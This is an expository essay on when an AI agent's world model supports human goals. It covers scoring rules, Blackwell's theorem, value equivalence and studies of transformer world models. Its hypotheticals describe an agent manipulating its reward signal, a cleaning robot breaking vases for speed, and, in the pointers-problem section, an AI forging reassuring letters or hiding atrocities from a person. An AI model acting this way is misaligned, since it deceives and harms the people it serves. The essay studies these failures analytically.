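# When must an AI agent's world model be compatible with human goals?

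## Agents, world models and goals

An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, and its world model is whatever in it determines its predictions of what follows from those actions. A chess program can have a perfect model of the board because the rules fix what every move does. A household robot has to learn most of its model from experience, and what it learns depends a good deal on what it needs for its job. Its makers judge its work by some score, such as the share of rooms it leaves clean. The robot can earn a high score with a model that leaves out, merges or misdescribes things that the people in the house care about. Work in reinforcement learning, decision theory and AI safety bears on the question of when an agent's success by its own score guarantees that its model is also fit for somebody else's goals.

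### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. A *state* describes the environment at one moment, such as where a robot and the dirt are in a room and what else the room contains. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as vacuuming or leaving the room. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If vacuuming a dirty room cleans it nine times in ten, the transition probability from dirty to clean under that action is 0.9. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as "vacuum if there is dirt, otherwise leave". If the agent accepts several goals, the policy gives an action for each combination of situation and goal.

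A *reward* is a number that scores a single step, say 1 when a room becomes clean and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, gives an example in which the discount factor is 0.99, so a single reward of 1 counts for about 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Because chance affects every step, agents aim to maximize the *expected return*, the average return over all possible outcomes. When a task ends after one action, as in the example below, the expected return equals the expected reward.

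*Regret* is how far an agent's result falls short of the best achievable result on the same goal. If the best policy cleans a room with probability 0.9 and the agent's policy does so with probability 0.8, its regret is 0.1. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a proportional measure, the failure rate $\delta$, which requires the agent to achieve each goal with at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable probability. In the cleaning example, the failure rate is one ninth. The paper illustrates the measure with a maintenance robot that must either repair a broken machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is hard, going straight to the machine may have a high failure rate, because the best policy is to find the engineer.

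An agent's *success standard* consists of the goals, rewards or scores by which its makers judge its performance. Its *task family* is the set or distribution of goals on which they require it to do well. A robot that only cleans has a task family with just one goal.

The agent described so far sees the full state, which real agents seldom do. Under *partial observation*, an agent receives only some of the relevant facts, perhaps with noise. Murphy points out that an agent that sees a door in a maze could be in many different places, each of which may require a different move. It must work out its position from its history of observations and moves. That position is a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that is not itself observed.

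An *ontology* is the set of variables and distinctions in which a model describes the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a small example. An agent's model describes a corridor of four places, and the agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The old goal assigned a value to each of four places, so someone or something has to decide what values to assign to the five. De Blanc uses "ontology" for the whole model, including transition probabilities. The narrower sense is more useful here because two models can share an ontology but disagree about the probabilities, or agree on every prediction they have in common while one draws distinctions the other lacks.

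### Explicit and implicit models

In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) complains that researchers use the term "world model" inconsistently, and distinguishes two senses. An explicit world model is a component that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, so the agent or an engineer can query it and chain its predictions to simulate possible futures. An implicit world model is predictive structure spread through a network's internal representations, with no separate component that anyone could extract and run.

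The game-playing program MuZero has an explicit model. It learns how its own internal states follow from one another and searches through the consequences of possible moves before it picks one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) probably gives the best worked example of an implicit model. The agent in that study plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. It has no built-in transition model and no module for learning one. The researchers trained very simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the network's internal activity. From the activity at a single square, a probe could predict whether and in which direction the agent would later push a box off that square, far better than a probe that saw only the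 board. When the researchers changed this activity by hand, they could steer the agent into carrying out a different plan. So the network predicts what its moves will lead to, although no part of it was designed as a model.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an implicit model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) set a fairly strict test. A simple function, such as a linear one, must map the network's internal state to a simplified representation of the world, and no equally simple function may produce that representation from the input. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's model is its own position on a floor plan of the living room. Good behaviour alone does not pass the test. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to say that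 the table contains a model of the game. Richens and colleagues instead define a world model as any approximation $\hat{P}$ of the transition probabilities with a bounded error, $|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)| \le \epsilon$, and require only that someone could compute it from the agent's policy.

The definition at the start, "whatever determines the agent's predictions", is deliberately broad and would include the lookup table. That seems right for a question about other people's goals. If a robot fails to foresee a breakage, the owner is no better off if the failure was in a policy rather than in a separate module. The distinction does matter to anyone who wants to inspect the model or state a new goal in its terms, because both are much easier when the model is a separate component.

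### The cleaning robot

The running example is adapted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), in which an office-cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The paper attributes this to a reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment. Such a reward implicitly gives no weight to the others, so even a tiny gain on the task is reason enough to damage something else. The vase is a good test case because the damage is avoidable. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that an agent can go around a vase if it takes a little longer, whereas it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

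Suppose a robot cleans rooms, half of which contain a vase, using either a fast or a slow method. The fast method leaves the room clean with probability 0.9 and, if there is a vase, breaks it with probability 0.5. The slow method leaves the room clean with probability 0.8 and breaks nothing. The robot earns 1 for a clean room and 0 otherwise. The owner also values a clean room at 1, but loses 1 for a broken vase.

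| Room | Method | Chance of a clean room | Chance of a broken vase | Robot's expected reward | Expected worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vase | Fast | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No vase | Slow | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Vase | Fast | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Vase | Slow | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The robot's world model records only dirt. It has two states, dirty and clean, and two transition probabilities that matter:

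$$P(\text{clean} \mid \text{dirty}, \text{fast}) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{clean} \mid \text{dirty}, \text{slow}) = 0.8.$$

The model predicts an expected reward of 0.9 for the fast method and 0.8 for the slow one. These predictions are exact in every room, because each method's chance of leaving a room clean is the same whether or not the room contains a vase. Merging the two kinds of room therefore introduces no error in the reward predictions, so more experience of cleaning would not change the model. The robot plans with this model and chooses the fast method in every room, and that policy has zero regret under the robot's own reward function.

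For the owner the same policy is worth

$$0.9 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65$$

per room, against 0.80 for a robot that always uses the slow method. (A robot that looked for a vase first and chose its method accordingly would do better than either, at 0.85.) Better cleaning would not close the gap. Even a fast method that never left a speck of dirt would be worth only 0.75 to the owner, and the dirt-only model would favour it all the more strongly.

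The robot's reward is incomplete, but adding a penalty for broken vases would not be enough to fix the problem. The robot could not apply the penalty, because no two states of its model differ in whether a vase is whole. The owner also could not have learned by watching the robot that its model leaves out vases, because a robot whose model included vases but whose reward ignored them would use the fast method in exactly the same rooms.

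A model that contains only dirt is worth taking seriously, because some simplification is unavoidable and engineers also leave things out on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent which is part of its world is smaller than that world, so it cannot store an accurate model of every detail. Murphy describes how a model of limited capacity that learns to predict whole images may use that capacity on the background and neglect small moving objects that matter for control. One remedy is not to require the model to predict whole images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero's model need not be able to reconstruct the scene, as long as it preserves the quantities needed for control. *TaskSense* (2026) filters task-irrelevant visual information out of the input before the model receives it. On a cleaning robot, such a filter could well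 remove the vase along with the wallpaper, which would be correct by the standard of the cleaning task.

Oh presents reuse as a main attraction of world models, because an agent can learn once how the environment responds to its actions and then apply that knowledge to new tasks by changing the reward. On this more hopeful view, a world model is neutral between goals, and a robot that had learned to predict everything its camera sees might serve the owner's goal. But the same tutorial describes the internal states of many modern models as keeping task-relevant structure and discarding irrelevant detail. Such a model can be reused for a new task only if that task needs the same details as the old one. The dirt-only model can serve any goal about dirt, but it cannot distinguish an intact vase from a broken one.

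### Three questions in one

When must an AI agent's world model be compatible with human goals? The example shows that this runs three questions together.

The robot's model predicts reward perfectly but makes no predictions about breakages, so whether it is accurate depends on what it is meant to predict. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, measures a model's value by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the model is good, because the robot and its owner score the same decisions differently.

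"Compatible" could mean that the owner's goal can be stated in the model, or only that planning with the model turns out well for the owner. A model can meet the second condition without meeting the first. If the fast method broke vases with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, it would be worth 0.85 to the owner, and an agent planning with the dirt-only model would choose the better of the two methods even though the model contains no vase.

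*Forced compatibility* means that every model that meets the agent's success standard is also compatible with the human goal. A single counterexample is enough to disprove it, and the dirt-only model is a counterexample for a robot that only cleans. A wider task family might force compatibility. For example, a robot that must also fetch vases on request, undamaged, can hardly do well with a model of dirt alone. It is much harder to judge by intuition how wide the family has to be, how much regret the argument allows, and whether the argument still works for things the agent never directly observes.

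## When a world model is accurate by the agent's own standard

The dirt-only model is inadequate for the owner because it leaves out vases. But when two models cover the same things, which one is more accurate can still depend on what someone wants to use them for, even if they only forecast a single yes-or-no event.

### Accuracy as a weighting of decisions

A *scoring rule* is a formula that penalizes a forecast based on what happens. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $x$, the penalty is $g_1(x)$ if the event happens and $g_0(x)$ if it doesn't. For the Brier score, a common rule, these penalties are $(1-x)^2$ and $x^2$. A rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes the probability is $y$ minimizes the expected penalty, $y\,g_1(x) + (1-y)\,g_0(x)$, by honestly reporting $x = y$.

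Some sensible-looking formulas fail this test. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and truth, added up over the colours, a person who gives every colour probability 0 gets a lower penalty than a person who gives each a third, whichever ball is drawn.

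Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected proper scoring rules to choices between two actions. Levinstein develops the result from the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If Alice carries one, she loses 1 unit if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing otherwise. She should therefore take it if her probability of rain exceeds 2/5. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.95 are equally good for this decision, since both are above the threshold. In general, for a decision with threshold $q$, she loses $1-q$ by refraining when the event happens and $q$ by acting when it doesn't, up to a factor for the size of the stakes.

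Alice seldom knows in advance which decisions her forecast will serve. Let $m(q)$ be the probability density of a decision with threshold $q$, multiplied by the average stakes of such decisions. Her expected losses from a forecast $x$ are then

$$g_1(x) = \int_x^1 (1-q)\,m(q)\,dq, \qquad g_0(x) = \int_0^x q\,m(q)\,dq .$$

Schervish's theorem, in Levinstein's version, states that these two functions always form a proper scoring rule and that, apart from a few degenerate cases, every proper scoring rule has this form. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea of building scoring rules from such simple losses to 1966 work by Shuford and colleagues.

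So a measure of accuracy includes a weighting of stakes. Setting $m(q) = 2$ gives the Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score corresponds to $m(q) = 1/(q(1-q))$, which puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Neither suits every purpose. Levinstein observes that someone buying insurance cares a good deal whether the chance of a house fire is 0.01 or 0.0001, but hardly at all whether it is one in a million or one in ten million.

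Many philosophers who work on accuracy would reject this reading because they regard accuracy as valuable in itself. Those who think that a single measure is correct usually choose the Brier score. Levinstein allows for that view. But a scoring rule has these weights whatever the reason for choosing it, and some recent work sets them deliberately. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses Schervish's representation to make the evaluation of medical classifiers reflect how serious different errors are. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores AI agents' confidence that they will finish a task, and includes a rule with $m(q)$ proportional to $q(1-q)^3$. That rule targets overconfidence, which can delay a handover to a human.

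### Two calibrated models that disagree about nothing but detail

Suppose that the cleaning robot can carry a vase to a shelf before it starts. Four equally common kinds of room differ in the risk that the robot will bump the table on which the vase stands. Moving the vase does not change that risk, but it saves a vase worth 1 if the bump comes, at a cost $t$ in time and trouble. Its expected gain is the risk minus $t$, so the robot should move the vase whenever the risk exceeds $t$. Two models forecast the bump:

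| Kind of room | True risk | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Model A merges the two riskier kinds of room, and model B merges the two safer ones. Both are *calibrated*, which means that events they give a probability of, say, 0.7 happen 70 per cent of the time. Comparing their forecasts with how often bumps occur would therefore reveal no error in either model.

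At a threshold of 0.12, model A leads to the right choice in every room. Model B leaves the vase on the table in rooms of kind 2 and loses $0.15 - 0.12 = 0.03$ there, or 0.0075 per room on average. At a threshold of 0.75, model B leads to the right choice in every room, while model A leaves the vase in rooms of kind 4 and loses 0.05 there, or 0.0125 per room on average. If the robot's makers value its time highly and set $t = 0.75$, model B is flawless by their standard. But an owner who is in no hurry, and for whom $t = 0.12$, would be worse off with model B than with model A, even if the robot adopted the owner's threshold. The makers and the owner agree on which event matters and on what a vase is worth, and differ only in how much they value the time the robot takes to move it.

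A general-purpose score does not avoid this problem. Compared with a forecaster who knows the true risks, model A's expected Brier penalty is higher by 0.005 and model B's by 0.00125, so model B looks four times better. Schervish's integrals show why: model A makes mistakes at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, model B only in the narrower band between 0.05 and 0.15, and the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Under the logarithmic score the shortfalls are about 0.012 and 0.007. Under the rule designed to penalize overconfident agents, the two models come within about 8 per cent of each other. For anyone whose thresholds all lie below one half, only model B can lead to mistakes.

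A narrow success standard constrains the world model even less. If the robot only faces $t = 0.5$, both models are perfect by that standard, and so is a cruder one that forecasts 0.1 for the safer rooms and 0.7 for the riskier ones. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, found the same thing when comparing formulas for combining two forecasts. Given reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the formulas returned values from 0.55 to 0.86, and four of them led to the same decision at a threshold of one half.

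### Better for every goal

Some comparisons between models hold for every decision-maker. A model that forecast all four risks correctly would do at least as well as A or B at any threshold. David Blackwell worked out the general condition in 1953. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) states his theorem for *information channels*, sources whose output depends, perhaps with noise, on the state of the world. Source $\kappa$ gives every rational decision-maker at least as high an expected reward as source $\mu$ if and only if someone could reproduce $\mu$ by passing the output of $\kappa$ through a further channel. Merging two kinds of room is one such further channel, which is why the complete model does at least as well as A and B.

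Blackwell's condition does not rank A and B, because neither is a blurred version of the other. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes a test for yes-or-no events, in which the better source's forecasts must be more spread out around the same average. Both models' forecasts average 0.4, but A's are more spread out at the low end and B's at the high end.

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) shows that the amount of information a source carries can't stand in for this condition. It gives examples in which one source carries less information than another by Shannon's standard measure, whatever the probabilities of the different states of the world, yet is better for some decision. A designer who maximizes the information in a robot's world model therefore has no guarantee that it will serve a particular owner better.

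Under Blackwell's condition, a guarantee for every goal about vases would require the robot's model to preserve everything an ideal observer could learn about the vases from the robot's sensors. The dirt-only model fails because no processing of a dirt reading reveals whether a vase is whole. The guarantee also holds only for a planner that interprets the model correctly. A model could contain all the information and still mislead a planner that takes badly calibrated forecasts at face value.

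### Models built for planning

Levinstein's analysis assumes that acting has no effect on whether the event happens, just as carrying an umbrella has no effect on whether it rains. Planning agents act to change what happens, so their models need a forecast for every action. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, the agent learns such a model and plans with it. The traditional way to learn the model is maximum likelihood, which fits the transition probabilities to observed transitions without considering how the agent will use the model.

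Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to judge a model only by the calculations that a planner will do with it. Planners of the kind they consider work with *value functions*, which assign each state a number, typically the return that the agent can expect from there. The planner improves its estimates by repeated *Bellman updates*. For a policy $\pi$ and a value function $v$, the update is

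$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s),\; S' \sim p(\cdot\mid s,A)}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big],$$

that is, the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. A learned model $\tilde m$ has its own reward function and transition probabilities, and hence its own update $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The models $m$ and $\tilde m$ are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal{V}$ if

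$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

This is probably the cleanest available definition of "accurate by the agent's own standard". The sets $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ define the standard. If a planner uses only these sets, a model that matches the true environment on them works as well for it as the true environment would.

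Enlarging either set can only shrink the class of acceptable models. If each room is described by whether it is clean and whether its vase is whole, there are four states and, with the fast and slow methods, eight combinations of state and action. For each combination, a model must give the probabilities of four next states. Three of these are free because the four add up to 1, so an unconstrained model has 24 free numbers. Requiring value equivalence for all functions of dirt fixes the probability that the room ends up clean for each combination, which leaves 16 free numbers. Adding functions of the vase fixes the probability that it ends up whole and leaves 8. Adding functions of both together, such as a bonus for a clean room with a whole vase, leaves none, so only the true transition probabilities are acceptable. Grimm and colleagues prove a general bound of $|\mathcal{S}|\,(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|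 - mk)$ on the dimensions of freedom, for $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, $m$ suitably independent policies and $k$ independent value functions.

The robot's planning doesn't reveal errors in the 16 free numbers. Let $v$ be 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one. From a dirty room, the true average of $v$ after the fast method is 0.9, and the dirt-only model also gives 0.9. A planner that starts from a function of dirt and looks for the best action produces only other functions of dirt, so the model gives the right average for every function the planner uses. Now let $v$ be 1 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken. The true average after the fast method is 0.5, but the dirt-only model can't give an average because it doesn't include the vase. If someone completes the model with vases that never break, it gives 1, and with vases that always break, it gives 0. Both completions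 are value equivalent to the truth for the robot's purposes.

Grimm and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage, and it is one for an agent with limited capacity. They prove that when a model is too small to get everything right, maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even if one of that size exists. In their tests on small navigation, catching and pole-balancing tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models, and the advantage was largest for models with the least capacity. They also interpret MuZero as an application of the principle, since its model is trained only to predict values, rewards and move probabilities along short sequences of actions. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), describes the benefit as the freedom to disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

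In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) asked how many goals are needed to determine an environment's transition probabilities uniquely. They suppose that an agent has learned *Q-values*, estimates of the return from each action in each state, for several goals. Each goal gives one linear equation for the unknown transition probabilities from a given state and action. In a finite environment with random transitions, their guarantee requires goals that span the state space, so at least as many goals as states. In a deterministic environment, one goal is enough if it gives every state a different value. A reward for clean rooms does not meet this condition, because it gives a room the same value whether the vase in it is whole or broken.

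### Prediction error and planning

Few engineers train for exact value equivalence. They usually minimize prediction error and hope that good plans follow. In 2020 Nathan Lambert and colleagues used the term *objective mismatch* for the difference between a model's training objective and the purpose it serves. As *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) recounts, they found that predictive accuracy and control performance are only loosely related, and that a lower prediction loss can accompany worse control. Although a perfect model would be good for planning, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that strong control does not require one.

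Work in 2026 has explained the mismatch better and measured it under tighter control. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's loss depends on the largest gap between the predicted and true costs of the plans it considers. In general, if no predicted cost is off by more than $\epsilon$, the true cost of the plan with the lowest predicted cost is at most $2\epsilon$ above the minimum. Average prediction error is a different quantity because it covers the training data, whereas a planner uses the model on any state its candidate plans might reach. The bound also depends on whose costs are used. In a room with a vase, the dirt-only model's $\epsilon$ is 0 for the robot's reward but 0.5 for the owner, because the model predicts a value of 0.9 for the fast method and its true value to the owner is 0.4.

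*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) reports the most direct experiment. An agent in an eight-by-eight grid must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six affect the right decision, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are irrelevant, such as a colour marking and the positions of wandering distractors. To make each model, the researchers added noise to the true dynamics of either the relevant or the irrelevant numbers. They then used the same planner with every model. One model reached the goal in 97 per cent of trials and another in 37 per cent, although their total error differed by only 1 per cent. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers.

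However, relevance depends on the task. In a second task in the same grid, the colour marking determines which of two goals is active, and the other becomes a fatal hazard. Errors about colour, which were harmless in the first task, now directly affect the decision, and the ranking of models with equal total error reverses. This is a quantified example of the vase problem. Wang and colleagues knew which numbers mattered because they had built the grid. When they tried to estimate relevance from a learned model instead, they reported a negative result.

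Other, less controlled results support the same conclusion. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of a planning model called LeWorldModel, compared three trained versions and found that the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst long-range planner. The versions also differed in how much history they took in, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studies game models that language models write as program code. Such a program can pass a check on sampled moves and still lose games because it gets a rare rule wrong that the sample hardly covers. Breakages in a well-run house are also rare, so they have little effect on a model's average error.

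Focusing on observations instead of rewards does not help. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) notes that an internal state can be sufficient for predicting future observations but insufficient for control if it drops distinctions that affect the reward. The exception is an ideal agent that keeps the exact probability of every hidden state and knows the true dynamics. Such an agent can compute the best plan for any reward that depends on those states.

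### High scores from incoherent models

In the grid experiment, the researchers put the faults in deliberately. Two studies by Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for faults in networks that had learned on their own and scored almost perfectly. These networks were *transformers*, the type of neural network behind language models, which learn by predicting the next item in a sequence.

The earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), represented taxi journeys in Manhattan as sequences of an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The researchers trained a separate network on each of three kinds of route between the pick-up and drop-off points: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered distances, and random walks. They never gave the networks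 a map. All three networks produced a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time, and the shortest-path network found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of origins and destinations.

Legal turns are weak evidence of an accurate map. The paper illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, using no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full. The paper therefore introduces stricter tests. One of them, *compression*, takes two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. A correct map would score 1. The shortest-path network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. A street map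 reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained impossible streets that would have had to pass over others. Routes from the true map, with errors added at the same rate, produced a much better reconstruction, so occasional errors could not explain the result.

The faults made the shortest-path network bad at handling detours. With no detours, 99 per cent of its routes were valid. When the researchers replaced one turn in a hundred with a random legal turn, the share fell to 69 per cent, and with one in ten it fell to 8 per cent. The network would have served a passenger who only ever wanted the shortest route, but one who asked to go round a closed street would have risked getting an invalid route.

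The later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets, using ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. On new solar systems its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a system that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have picked this up easily, since the force follows from the masses and the distance. The researchers also searched for the formula that best described these predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample the predicted force varied as $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is a mass, and did not depend on distance. The same search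 recovered Newton's law from a comparison model with access to the true state.

This result needs careful interpretation because it concerns what a network learns from a little further training, which is not quite the same as what its existing predictions rest on, and because orbits can be predicted without forces. It still matters here because a human goal may well depend on a quantity that the agent's score leaves out, and the orbit network shows that predicting one quantity almost perfectly can be of little help in predicting a closely related one.

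The same paper suggests what such networks learn instead. It took networks that played legal moves in the board game Othello and trained them further to report the whole board. The reported board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the right board. The networks tended to treat different positions alike if those positions allowed the same moves. Training had thus produced a model like the dirt-only one, which keeps the distinctions that the score rewards and blurs others.

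### Larger and more varied training

One objection is that these networks were small and their training was narrow. Larger systems with richer training might learn the true map because no other map would fit all their data. Later work on the taxi problem provides a fairly good test of this.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the internal activity of the taxi networks and reports a highly faithful map in the random-walk network. The researchers could read off the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they altered the activity to represent another intersection, the network chose the right move from there in 93 per cent of test scenes. The conclusion of the 2024 study was therefore too harsh on this network. Its illegal moves came mainly from errors in tracking its position on a good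 map, especially on long journeys of a kind that was rare in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the network's compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

The results were different for the networks trained on shortest paths. The table lists the scores from Vafa and colleagues' taxi study alongside the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read reliably.

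| Training routes | Sequences | Parameters | Compression | Valid routes, 10% random detours | Intersections readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Altered shortest paths | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The second network was no better than the first, despite having about ten times as much data and seventeen times as many parameters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers helped substantially on this task, while widening them hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues found that a random-walk network with 48 narrow layers and 88 million parameters coped with detours better than the one with 1.5 billion. Variety in the training data seems to have mattered most, but the random-walk set was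 also the largest, so the effects of variety and amount of data can't be fully separated. The training objective mattered too, and networks that also had to predict their own next internal state represented the streets best.

That supports the reply, and the 2024 maps are no longer good evidence that sequence prediction can't produce a coherent model. But random walks use all the streets, and each street affects which turns are legal, so the score depended on the whole map. Even then, the network still makes some errors. It stores intersections with the same legal turns close together, so when it confuses two of them, the next turn is usually still legal. The confusion still matters to a passenger who wants to avoid one of those intersections.

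The most encouraging case comes from Letcher and colleagues, who trained an agent to move a simulated arm to four target positions and extracted a transition model from its Q-values. The model was accurate about velocities, which were not part of the rewards, and planning with it was nearly optimal for new goals such as reaching a given angular velocity. So an agent can learn about things its rewards don't measure. But velocity determines where the arm will be next, so an agent can't get good at reaching positions while ignoring it. A broken vase doesn't affect where the dirt is, so the dirt-only model stays perfect by the robot's score no matter how many rooms there are or how much they vary. Proofs that broad competence requires an accurate model therefore rely on a wide range of goals rather than a large amount of experience.

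## Which model's variables a human goal refers to

So far the owner's goal has assigned 1 to a clean room and minus 1 to a broken vase. The distinctions between clean and dirty, and between whole and broken, come from the owner's model, not from the room itself. A robot can act on the goal only if something in its own model corresponds to those distinctions.

### What a goal can be a function of

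The simplest way to avoid the difficulty is to define the goal by what the agent observes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, maximizes the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc notes that the set of possible observation sequences stays the same however much an agent revises its model, so this kind of goal never loses its meaning. But the agent's builders care about the environment, for which the reward signal is only a proxy, and an agent may find it easier to manipulate the signal than to change the world.

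Nobody has ever known the complete physical state of the world, and people had goals long before they knew about quantum fields. This is a reason to doubt the other extreme, that a human goal is a function of that complete state.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its interactions and then compute utility from that model. Hibbard argues through two examples that this prevents agents from deluding themselves by tampering with their own observations. But the designers don't know in advance what the learned model will look like, so they must write the goal as a specification that the agent later matches to structures in the model. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) developed a formal theory for a related case, in which the agent never perceives its reward directly but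 can estimate it through experiments, some of them costly.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human goals are also functions of a model, namely the one in the person's head. The argument represents a person as an ideal decision-maker who chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\,u(X) \mid a\,],$$

where $X$ stands for the variables of the person's own causal model, $u$ is the person's utility function, and the expectation uses the person's own beliefs.

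Most of these variables are latent. Eyes register light, and people infer trees, cars and other people from it. The inference can fail even with perfect eyesight, since what looks like a smile may be a grimace. Some variables that matter to a person never enter their thoughts. Suppose $u$ is a sum with one term for each person's happiness. Someone choosing a present for a friend needs to compare only the friend's term, but the terms for strangers are still part of $u$. Such choices therefore can't be used to infer how much the chooser values the happiness of people the choices never affect.

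People also want the variables to actually have good values, not just to believe that they do. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily, and may never find out. If an AI forged cheerful letters from the friend, the person would become more confident that the friend is happy, but the hope would be no closer to coming true.

Wentworth's main example shows how an AI could confuse the two. Suppose it tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The AI doesn't yet know that the genocide matters, so none of the pictures show it, and the person ranks that world equal to a peaceful one. In a few other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The theory that the person objects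 to genocide fits these rankings, but the theory that they object to seeing it in the news fits even better. An AI that acted on the second theory would hide the killing from the person.

Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't help much. The person would then have to predict what each action leads to, and their model may be too inaccurate to do so or may not contain the action. Wentworth gives the example of premodern thinkers, whose model may not have included genetic engineering.

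The last premise is that a variable in a person's model may correspond to nothing in the AI's model or in the physical world. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, but there are no ghosts. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables a person cares about, and to define what "correspond" means. Without a solution, an AI can either plan with the person's model and inherit its mistakes, or plan with its own model, in which the inputs of $u$ may be undefined.

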